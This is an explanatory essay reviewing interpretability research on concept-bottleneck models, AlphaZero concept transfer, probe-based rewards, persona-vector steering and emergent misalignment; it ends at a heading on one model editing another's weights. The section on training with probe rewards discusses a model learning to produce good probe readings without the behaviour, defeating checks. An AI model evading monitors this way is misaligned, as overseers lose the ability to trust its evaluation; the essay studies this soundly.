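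On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those six models ranged from Llama 2 at 48.2% to OLMo 2 at 67.3%. After instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of six tests, while Llama 3 scored 55.4%. We can't tell from these comparisons how much the concepts lowered Steerling's scores, because the models also differ in data and training method.

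### How much work the concepts do

Three of the report's measures bear on whether the concept layer does what its labels suggest:

| Measure | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output score from concepts | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Match between a named concept's top words and its label, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Correlation between named and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

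All three measures improved with compute in the smaller models, which is the basis for the claim that larger models become easier to understand. But the first measure counts named and discovered concepts together, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute. Mistral both wrote the labels and graded how well they matched the words. Instruction training nearly doubled the correlation between the two groups of concepts, and the researchers can only guess why.

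Madsen and colleagues also claim that the concept layer avoids superposition, because each concept has its own embedding. But some of the 33,732 embeddings must still overlap, since they share only 4,096 dimensions. The discovered concepts share even fewer dimensions, because the team saved memory by building all 101,196 of those concepts' embeddings from the same 256 vectors.

In *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected that training on labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this, since an active concept contributes to the final score by simple arithmetic. But the concept layer reads $h$ only after every transformer layer has run, so a concept may label a decision that earlier layers reached in some other way. Neither the arithmetic nor the measures above can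 rule this out.

### Steering with a built-in direction

Researchers steer Steerling towards a concept by adding the concept's embedding to the activations. This is the same as adding a direction estimated after training, except that they don't have to estimate it, because the embedding is already one of the model's weights. In an early company test, described in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered the model towards 100 concepts, using 20 prompts for each. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the text kept 84% of its quality score.

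A later test on 72 concepts compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either of the other scores is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
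| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it clearly reduced output quality. For roughly a third of concepts, the detector's score stayed near zero however strongly the researchers injected the embedding. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which included no such injections. The architecture guarantees only that the embedding affects the output after the last layer, but steering adds it to earlier layers, which may represent the same concept along a different direction or not use it at all.

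They therefore trained the model to respond to injected concept embeddings. During short phases of the further training, they injected a concept's embedding at tokens that expressed the concept, and rewarded the model for activating the matching detector and for giving more probability to the concept's characteristic words. In a smaller experiment, further training raised the harmonic mean from 1.02 to 1.09 without these phases and to 1.19 with them. Some of the gain may be superficial, since a model can earn the second reward by using more of a topic's vocabulary.

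### Does a fixed list hold the model back?

A list of concepts that people can name may leave out other concepts a model would have learned. In arguing for new words, Hewitt and colleagues assumed that machines have some concepts that people lack. Steerling's list also came from tags written by a language model, Mistral, so it covers only concepts that Mistral detected and could describe in a few words.

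Steerling's named concepts don't have to represent everything the model needs, because the discovered concepts can capture other regularities and the residual captures the rest. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, which forced every prediction through the two groups of concepts. The model's capability dropped enough that they put it back. This suggests that a strict bottleneck would have limited the model, even with 100,000 unlabelled concepts. Steerling avoids this limit only by letting some of the computation bypass its concepts, so the model isn't fully interpretable.

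### Adding a concept to a finished model

The team fixed the list of concepts before training and left expandable lists for future work. They report no attempt to add a concept after training. To try this, outsiders would have to write their own training code, because the software Guide Labs released can only run the model.

The smallest addition would be one detector and one embedding, each with 4,096 weights. Someone could train these on labelled passages while keeping the rest of the model frozen, but this would change only the explanation of the model's output. In the rented-flat example, suppose the new concept is refunds, with an embedding of (0.2, 0.5) and a strength of 1. The concept now accounts for the entire 0.5 that the residual contributed, so the score for "deposit" is still 3.4. To change what the model writes, someone would also have to steer with the new embedding or train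 the model further.

If the model is frozen, the new detector also can't separate cases that produce the same $h$. Steerling's design has an advantage over a probe because the penalty for wrong labels can also adjust the transformer layers below. Training with a new label could make those layers represent a new distinction, which would count as adding a concept. This would require many labelled passages, and tests for damage to the layers' other functions.

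The original training may already have done this for some of the 33,732 names, but that can't be confirmed from the published results. Researchers could test it by probing the small models trained with and without the concept layer. If they found a concept only in the models with the layer, that would be evidence that the labels had added it. Madsen and colleagues compare the two groups' losses, but not which concepts they represent.

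### Naming the discovered concepts

Researchers identify a discovered concept by looking at the tokens its embedding promotes most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages, for typing errors and for broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, most discovered concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, and most named concepts between 0.35 and 0.45. The model learned the discovered concepts without labels, but its designers chose how many slots to give them, allowing three for every named concept. A trial with five brought no measurable gain.

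People already have all the concepts in these examples. The method favours familiar concepts because a reader has to recognise a theme in a list of tokens. A concept that people lack might produce a list with no obvious theme, which would be hard to tell from noise.

Guide Labs also offers readers a game in which they match five concept names to five groups of tokens. It reports no results from the game, and a good score would show only that the names fit the groups. To show that people had learned a new concept from Steerling, researchers would have to choose a concept those people couldn't apply beforehand, then test them on unfamiliar passages.

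## Finding a concept in AlphaZero and teaching it to another network and to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts that people might not know, then tried to teach them to a weaker network and to four top grandmasters. They released an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, as a preprint in 2023.

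DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, but arrived at much of what people know about chess. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, researchers can read many human chess concepts from its activations. Anyone looking for unfamiliar concepts there has to separate them from many familiar ones.

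### From a choice of moves to a vector

AlphaZero consists of a network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's outcome (the value). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves. It records how often it visited each branch and the branch's estimated value. The result is one chosen line of play and many rejected ones.

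Schut and colleagues assume that a plan has a reason, and that the reason shows up as a direction in activation space. They therefore look for a vector $v$ that gives higher readings along the chosen line than along a rejected one. Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ its activations after $t$ moves of the rejected line. The problem is

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

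where $T$ is the length of the line. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the entries' sizes, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small forces most entries to zero, which is how the researchers try to strip the concept of irrelevant detail. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours.

The published formula has a gap, since $v = 0$ satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum of absolute values. A working version needs a margin, for example a difference of at least 1. Suppose a layer has two activations. After one move they are (3, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2) on the rejected line, and after two moves they are (4, 2) and (1, 3). The differences are (2, −1) and (3, −1). The vectors (0, −1) and (0.5, 0) both meet the margin each time, but the solver returns (0.5, 0) because its sum is half as large. That vector gives the second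 activation no weight.

Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. If a concept matters to only one player, they use every second position. They also add rejected lines that leave the chosen one at later moves. With $j$ for the point of departure, the constraints become

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T,\; j \le T-5$$

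The extra comparisons make it harder for a vector to satisfy the constraints by accident or by mixing several unrelated ideas. The researchers left out pairs of lines when AlphaZero did not rank one clearly above the other.

### Can the vector teach another network anything?

A vector is still likely to fit by chance. One of the two layers they searched has 16,384 activations, and a single starting position supplies far fewer constraints than that, so many different vectors will fit. A vector that fits may describe only a peculiarity of that position.

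The researchers require that a concept be teachable. They run AlphaZero's search on other positions and keep those where the same $v$ again separates the chosen line from a rejected one. These positions are the concept's prototypes. The student must be able to play chess but lack the concept, so they use the latest saved version from AlphaZero's training that agrees with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

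They then train the student on a random part of the prototypes by minimising

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is a network's list of move probabilities for position $x$. The student learns from AlphaZero's preferences among moves and never receives $v$. The test is how often its favourite move matches AlphaZero's on the prototypes they held back.

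As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again using AlphaZero's preferences as the target. Students trained on the prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small training set, the students trained on prototypes reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach through self-play. The comparison with self-play makes the vectors look more useful than they are, because copying a strong teacher is easier than finding good moves alone. The comparison with random positions is fairer, since the teacher was the same in both cases.

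That control also showed that students trained on a concept's prototypes did better even on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of what they learned was useful chess in general. Perhaps the vectors select unusually instructive positions, which would help a student whether or not the positions share one idea. But Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would bring no improvement, which suggests that a vector has to capture something real to select instructive positions.

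The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, so the successful students show only what the best vectors could do. A typical solution to the optimisation problem did not teach a student enough to pass the filter.

### Is the concept new to people?

A teachable concept may still be one that every club player knows. Schut and colleagues first tried to avoid such concepts by focusing on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, preferred different moves. Ideas that decide such positions presumably came late in training.

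The team also ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the results. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and positions from human games spanned 7,857. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions spanned almost the same number (728 and 730), so greater variety on the board doesn't seem to explain the differences in the two layers. The team searched for concepts in both layers.

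The novelty filter asks which set of directions describes a concept vector better. Let $u_i^h$ be the main directions of the human games and $u_i^a$ those of AlphaZero's games. With $k$ directions from each, the score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

For example, if $v$ = (1, 2), the human games might supply the direction (1, 0) and AlphaZero's games the direction (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 1 but not the 2, which leaves a squared error of 4. AlphaZero's direction leaves a squared error of 1, so the score is 4 − 1 = 3. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

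I find this filter much weaker than the first. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the vector better than human games do, but the vector could still be present in human chess. Grandmasters may also understand ideas that they rarely risk in serious games. The network used for the measurement learned entirely from AlphaZero's games, so it may draw finer distinctions among positions like those.

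Later work on a different chess network gives some support for searching the late layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used sparse vectors and two other kinds of probe to look for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The sparse vectors identified well-defined concepts with about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the late layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way. Accuracy may also fall because these layers drop information that no longer affects the choice of move, or hold it in a form that the probes can't read, as happened with Othello.

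They also trained concept vectors on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. A concept vector may therefore partly track familiar arrangements of pieces that tend to accompany the concept. The AlphaZero study used only standard chess, so it did not test its concepts this way.

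### One concept on the board

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in detail, using two of the positions that a grandmaster saw. In the first, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it two squares further along the diagonal, to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 after all.

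The black pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the black king's shelter, though White seems to have wasted a move. Black castles, and the two sides exchange pieces on d4, leaving White's queen there. A black knight moves to g4, exposing the queen to a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures.

White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. Players sometimes sacrifice a queen to force checkmate or win material back at once, but here White just continues developing pieces. White is better only because the black pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost. The purpose of the odd bishop move is therefore to make the queen sacrifice work four moves later.

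In the second position, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2. After several moves on the other side of the board, it pushes a pawn to b4, next to its own king, and lets the black queen take it with check. The king moves into the corner, and the opened lines favour White. The grandmaster missed this idea too. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain what the queen was doing on d2, but called the pawn push "not natural".

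In both positions, a quiet move improves White's pieces and prepares a sacrifice that benefits White only in the long run. This is the researchers' own summary, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear exactly what the examples share. They also fitted a graph relating AlphaZero's concepts to human-labelled ones, and the graph linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing for the long term are both old ideas in chess, but their combination in these positions surprised the grandmaster. So for a human player, this concept looks like a combination of familiar ones, plus a sense of when the combination works. Schut and colleagues make a similar point about the discovered concepts generally, but add that any description in existing words will make a concept sound familiar, and that a truly new one may need a new word.

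### Four grandmasters

All four players held or had held a world championship title. In phase 1, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts by naming the best continuation. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to phase 1 or phase 3 and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

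Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a total that apparently counts the phase 1 puzzles twice. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player +6, which would match a score of 7 out of 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the bishop and the queen, the score rose from zero to two out of four.

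The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but I can't reproduce that standard error. If scores rise on eight concepts and fall on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Even this calculation assumes that the results for the 13 concepts are independent, though they came from only four people. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

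### What else could have raised the scores

All four grandmasters improved, but the study had no comparison group for them. The control for the student networks was random positions with AlphaZero's answers, and no grandmasters were given these instead. One of the four started from zero, so that player's score could not have fallen. The players may also have improved because they had warmed up, or because the phase 3 puzzles happened to be easier.

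The most worrying possibility is that the players learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts. After a dozen solutions in which the natural move was often wrong, a strong player would look harder for strange moves and be more willing to give up material, which would raise their score on any puzzle of this type. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it affects top players less, because they look for non-obvious ideas anyway. They may be right, but the student networks also improved on positions outside the concept they had studied.

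Each player studied a different set of concepts, so the researchers could easily have added a control by giving every player some phase 3 puzzles from another player's set. If scores had risen only on the concepts a player had studied, general habits couldn't have explained the gain.

People can learn from a superhuman program without anyone reading its activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), citing Shin and colleagues, reports that human Go players improved after superhuman Go programs appeared, by breaking with traditional strategies. Chess masters who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often advanced a rook's pawn far up the board to restrict the enemy king. The test of concept vectors is therefore whether grandmasters learn more from positions chosen with them than they would from an equal number of AlphaZero's games.

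The study also did not test players on near misses, positions that resemble a concept but where it does not apply. Every puzzle in phase 3 was an instance of a concept the player had studied, so a player who had only learned to sacrifice more often would not have scored worse for it.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how much near misses matter when testing explanations of chess moves. They asked language models to find a property that held in positions after a good move but not after a weaker one, and to write it as a short program. They then tested each property on unseen positions, including near misses that began with the same good move but later lost the advantage. Each property's score was its accuracy on the group of positions it handled worst. Claude Fable 5 averaged only 3.1%. One of its properties checked only that the white queen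 was on d1 and the black queen on a5. This fitted all the examples the model had seen, but it also held in every near miss.

Their own method, BinProp, first collects properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then picks those that fit the given case. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the simpler ones 60% of the time, although the margin of error includes 50%. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved the players' play.

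BinProp doesn't use a chess engine's internal representations, and its properties are limited to what a language model can generate and write down. The AlphaZero method can find plans that nobody has described, but it can't put them into words. Anyone can run one of BinProp's programs on a new position to check whether the property holds, whereas the grandmasters had to guess AlphaZero's idea from four examples. The study scored only their moves, so it doesn't show whether a player who found the right move had understood the concept that AlphaZero's vector represents or a similar one that leads to the same move.

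### What passed between the systems

The experiment with the student networks is good evidence that a concept can be passed from one system to another through internal representations. The vector was derived from AlphaZero's activations without human labels. The student learned far more from positions chosen with the vector than from random ones, although AlphaZero supplied the answers in both cases. So the vector must have carried information about something that a weaker player could learn. The grandmasters' results also suggest this, but they are much weaker evidence because their experiment lacked that control.

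The vector was used only to choose the teaching positions, and was not added to the student's activations or written into its weights. The student learned by ordinary gradient descent on AlphaZero's move probabilities, and the grandmasters learned by studying solved puzzles. Steering the student directly with the vector might not have worked, even though the two networks share a design, because a direction that AlphaZero uses late in training may mean something else, or nothing, in an earlier version.

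This indirect method works even when the learner's internal representations have nothing in common with the teacher's, but it doesn't show what the student gained. The student network rarely chose AlphaZero's moves before training. It may already have represented the relevant features but given them too little weight, in which case training made it use a distinction it could already draw. Or training may have taught it to distinguish positions it had previously represented alike. Probing the student's activations on the same positions before and after training would help decide between these explanations.

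## Using internal features to guide training: feature rewards and steering during fine-tuning

The AlphaZero study used concept vectors only to select training positions. Thomas McGrath, who worked on learning from AlphaZero while at DeepMind, wants to use interpretability to direct training much more closely. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), he proposes "intentional design", which means using interpretability tools to choose what a model learns from each training example. Gradient descent would still make all the changes to the weights, and he does not want to write networks by hand or build human rules of thumb into them.

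McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire, which sells a platform called Silico for designing models in this way. Goodfire published his essay the same month it announced a new funding round. Its researchers also wrote or co-wrote three of the main studies below.

### Several lessons in one example

McGrath's example is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths, but it also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate these lessons, he splits the gradient with a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $a_{i,t}$ at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient for the activations at that token, the feature's score over a text of $T$ tokens is

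$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a large negative score means training on the text would strengthen the feature. The features affected by the pirate text include maths, pirate speech, encouraging language and sentences that open with "So".

Ordinary training keeps all of these changes or none. McGrath wants a user to be able to say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" and have the training program keep the maths and drop the rest. A language model could also make these choices for every example by following a written set of principles.

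According to McGrath, deleting the pirate-speech direction from the gradient fails to remove pirate speech, because the data still reward it and the model learns another way to produce it. He calls the lesson "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. The introduction to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him and his colleague Dan Balsam, explains that successful methods change what the loss rewards, which removes the incentive to learn the unwanted behaviour.

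### A reward from the model's own activations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts. Scoring is easy for a maths problem with a known answer, but checking the facts in a long biography takes an expert or a strong model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace most of this checking with probes. They apply a five-step method to Gemma-3-12B-IT, using about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history.

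1. Gemma answers the questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out each checkable claim and searches the web to see whether it is supported.
2. The researchers train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination, meaning that Gemma made it up.
3. When the estimate is high, they ask Gemma in a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
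4. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the response. One is for retractions and the other for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by scores for readability and relevance, so a response that scores 0.9, 1 and 0.5 earns 0.45. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also push the model towards a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions. In one example, Gemma credits Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, then corrects the number to seven.

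The probe uses Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdict on a claim. Given a random hallucinated claim and a random supported one, it rates the hallucinated one as more suspect 94% of the time. Prasad and colleagues describe the probe's output as the model's belief about its own claim, which is a less cautious description than a prediction of Gemini's verdict.

Gemma's written output does not reflect all of this information. When choosing among 256 candidate responses for each hallucination, the reward probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, suggests that Gemma may hallucinate anyway because earlier training rewarded confident writing, because it treats the task as closer to fiction, or because the part of the network that checks facts has little influence on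 the output.

### Where the 58% comes from

The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. But this figure is for the trained model with the probes still watching it and picking the best of 32 responses to each suspect claim. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of it | 35 |
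| Corrections and retractions deal with individual claims | 13 |

Only the first part is a change in what the model writes without help. Even before this training, Gemma with the probes and inserted corrections already achieved a reduction of about 31%.

The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't get the 10% by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

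Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final results, so a consistent error in its judgement would make the method look better than it is. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand. The probes also missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to properly handle 42% of the ones they caught.

### Does training on a measure spoil it?

Some people in AI safety call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", because they want to use the same tools to check finished models. If training rewards a good reading on a probe, the model may learn to produce the reading without the behaviour, and the probe would no longer be a useful check. McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method have this problem.

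His first reply is that the reward probes should read a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes the text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes read the copy's activations. The model in training can then raise its reward only by writing different text, because the probes don't read its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice problems, uses a frozen copy for the same reason.

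Freezing doesn't guarantee that the probe's scores are accurate. The probe gave one failed correction in the paper a score of 0.785. The readability and relevance scores reduce this problem somewhat. Better evidence comes from Gemini's separate grading, in which the share of successful responses rose during training.

The second reply is that the probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among responses, the success rates were essentially the same with the trained model's activations as with the original model's. On the trained model, about 85% of the claims that the detection probes flagged were hallucinations. The comparison of activations used a single training run, and the researchers say that more optimisation could change the result.

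They conclude that it was easier here for the model to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe. I think factual claims are a favourable case, because a model can earn the reward honestly just by retracting what it isn't sure of. The result is weaker evidence about behaviour that is much harder to learn than to imitate.

McGrath's third reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, while a test before release could use slow tools that need much more, such as language models that answer questions about another model's activations. He admits that this is still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together.

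### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Another approach changes the model's activations during fine-tuning instead of the reward. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025, in work with Anthropic. To find the vector for malice, researchers prompt a model to answer questions as an evil character and then as the opposite, and subtract the mean activations for the second set of answers from those for the first.

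Steering at run time would subtract the evil vector to make a model less evil. Preventative steering instead adds the vector throughout fine-tuning on bad data and removes it when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model does not need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Suppose the model's activations have a reading of 1 along the evil direction, and fitting the data requires a reading of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's reading is 4. If researchers use a steering vector to add 3 during training, the total is already 4, so the model's own reading can stay at 1. If they add 5, the total is 6, so training lowers the model's own reading to −1. Removing the vector then leaves the model less evil than it was before training.

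In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found signs of this overshoot. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice and had another model rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Strength of the added vector | Evil score after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

The model fit the data best with the vector at a strength of 0.75, but protection kept improving well above that. At strength 2, the fine-tuned model's own activations were 7.0 lower along the evil direction than before fine-tuning, compared with 5.7 higher when the model was trained without the vector. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

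The researchers also directly tested McGrath's claim about deleting gradients. When they removed the evil component from the gradient at every layer, the model still scored 89.6 after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 normally. When they forced the component to point away from evil, the score was 0.5. But the direction of the gradient can't be the whole explanation, because removing this component during preventative steering weakened the protection without ending it.

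Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning things that researchers want it to learn. When the malicious training answers were all in capital letters, the model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the model trained with the vector at strength 2 wrote only 50.8% in capitals. The method reduced the trait in every test across six traits and four models, but the hallucination score for Qwen2.5-7B only fell from 99.3 to 86.0.

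Side effects can be larger than the intended effect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on answers full of hallucinations. The strongest steering they tried left the hallucination trait at 70–95%, but it greatly changed how the models handled harmful requests. In the largest model, the success rate of such requests fell from 91.2% to 6.3%. The fine-tuning data seem to have weakened refusal, and the steering vector may have counteracted this. With a vector for flattery, the changes were smaller and sometimes went the wrong way. In Llama, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so checking them alone would not have revealed these effects. Each result comes from a single run.

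### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse. Researchers choose a few directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the activations at every training step. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, then

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Later layers receive $h'$, so a change along the removed directions can't lower the loss, and the model has to fit the data in other ways. Deleting a direction from the gradient is a weaker intervention, because the concept can still affect the output.

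The method suits emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow field starts to behave badly in other areas too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when a small set of persona directions was removed throughout such a fine-tune, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.0% of unrelated questions. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%, almost the same as with no intervention. However, the random directions may have carried less of the model's activity, so removing them may have disturbed the model less.

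It isn't clear how long such protection lasts. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a related method that discourages a fixed set of features from growing stronger during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned when training continued long enough. The evidence suggested that the model had started using other features or layers, as McGrath would expect.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in nine experiments where the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off than both preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards. The margins of error were wide, and the ranking varied a lot between experiments.

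### Choosing among concepts the model has

These methods mostly determine which existing concepts a model uses to fit its training data. A persona vector comes from a model that can already play the character, and concept ablation removes existing directions. Similarly, training with feature rewards made Gemma act on a distinction already present in its activations.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this from reinforcement learning. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about training that maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the original model $\pi_0$. The best possible outcome is

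$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer and a flattering one, and the flattering one earns 1.1 more reward because raters like flattery. With $\beta = 1$, training makes it three times as likely as the plain answer, so it appears 75% of the time. If researchers subtract 1.1 times a flattery score, read from a probe or feature, the two answers stay equally likely. But an answer with no probability under $\pi_0$ still has none afterwards, whatever the reward.

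Real models rarely rule anything out completely, but if a model hardly ever shows a trait, Bhalla and colleagues consider it almost impossible for this kind of training to teach that trait without broadly damaging the model. To test their methods on invented traits, such as mentioning goblins in every answer, they first had to teach the traits by training the model to imitate rewritten answers to 5% of the training prompts.

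They also used sparse autoencoder features to predict what a model would learn from a set of preferred and rejected answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what changed after training across the whole dataset, and 58% for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt. Using this method, they found that Dolci, a widely used public dataset, contained examples that taught models to comply with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the method as a way to find such problems before training. But the features come from the model before this training, so the predictions can't cover concepts the model has no features for yet.

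One experiment by Riché and colleagues did involve something the model couldn't do. They invented a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8 and so on, so that the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". No prompt could get the model to use it. The model learned the cipher slowly through ordinary fine-tuning on French answers written in it. The quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples and just above 0.20 after 50,000.

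Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, because a prompt can't elicit an ability the model doesn't have. Riché and colleagues instead trained a LoRA adapter on the unwanted ability, kept it attached and frozen during the main training, and then removed it. Because the adapter supplied the cipher, training put little pressure on the remaining weights to learn it. The resulting models answered in ordinary French without reliably acquiring the cipher, although their training data never included an unencoded French word. This experiment comes closest to adding a concept, but the new ability came from thousands of examples, and the intervention only determined whether the finished model kept it.

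## One model editing another's weights: GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.5-0.8B

Until recently, people chose what to change in a network, and a formula or gradient descent made the change. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had a language model do both. In their post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of other networks and a request in plain English. Its tasks were to describe what the networks did, repair them or write new ones, all without gradient descent. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists eight such experiments and repeats them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The largest claim concerns the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model.

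### A model that could not stop thinking

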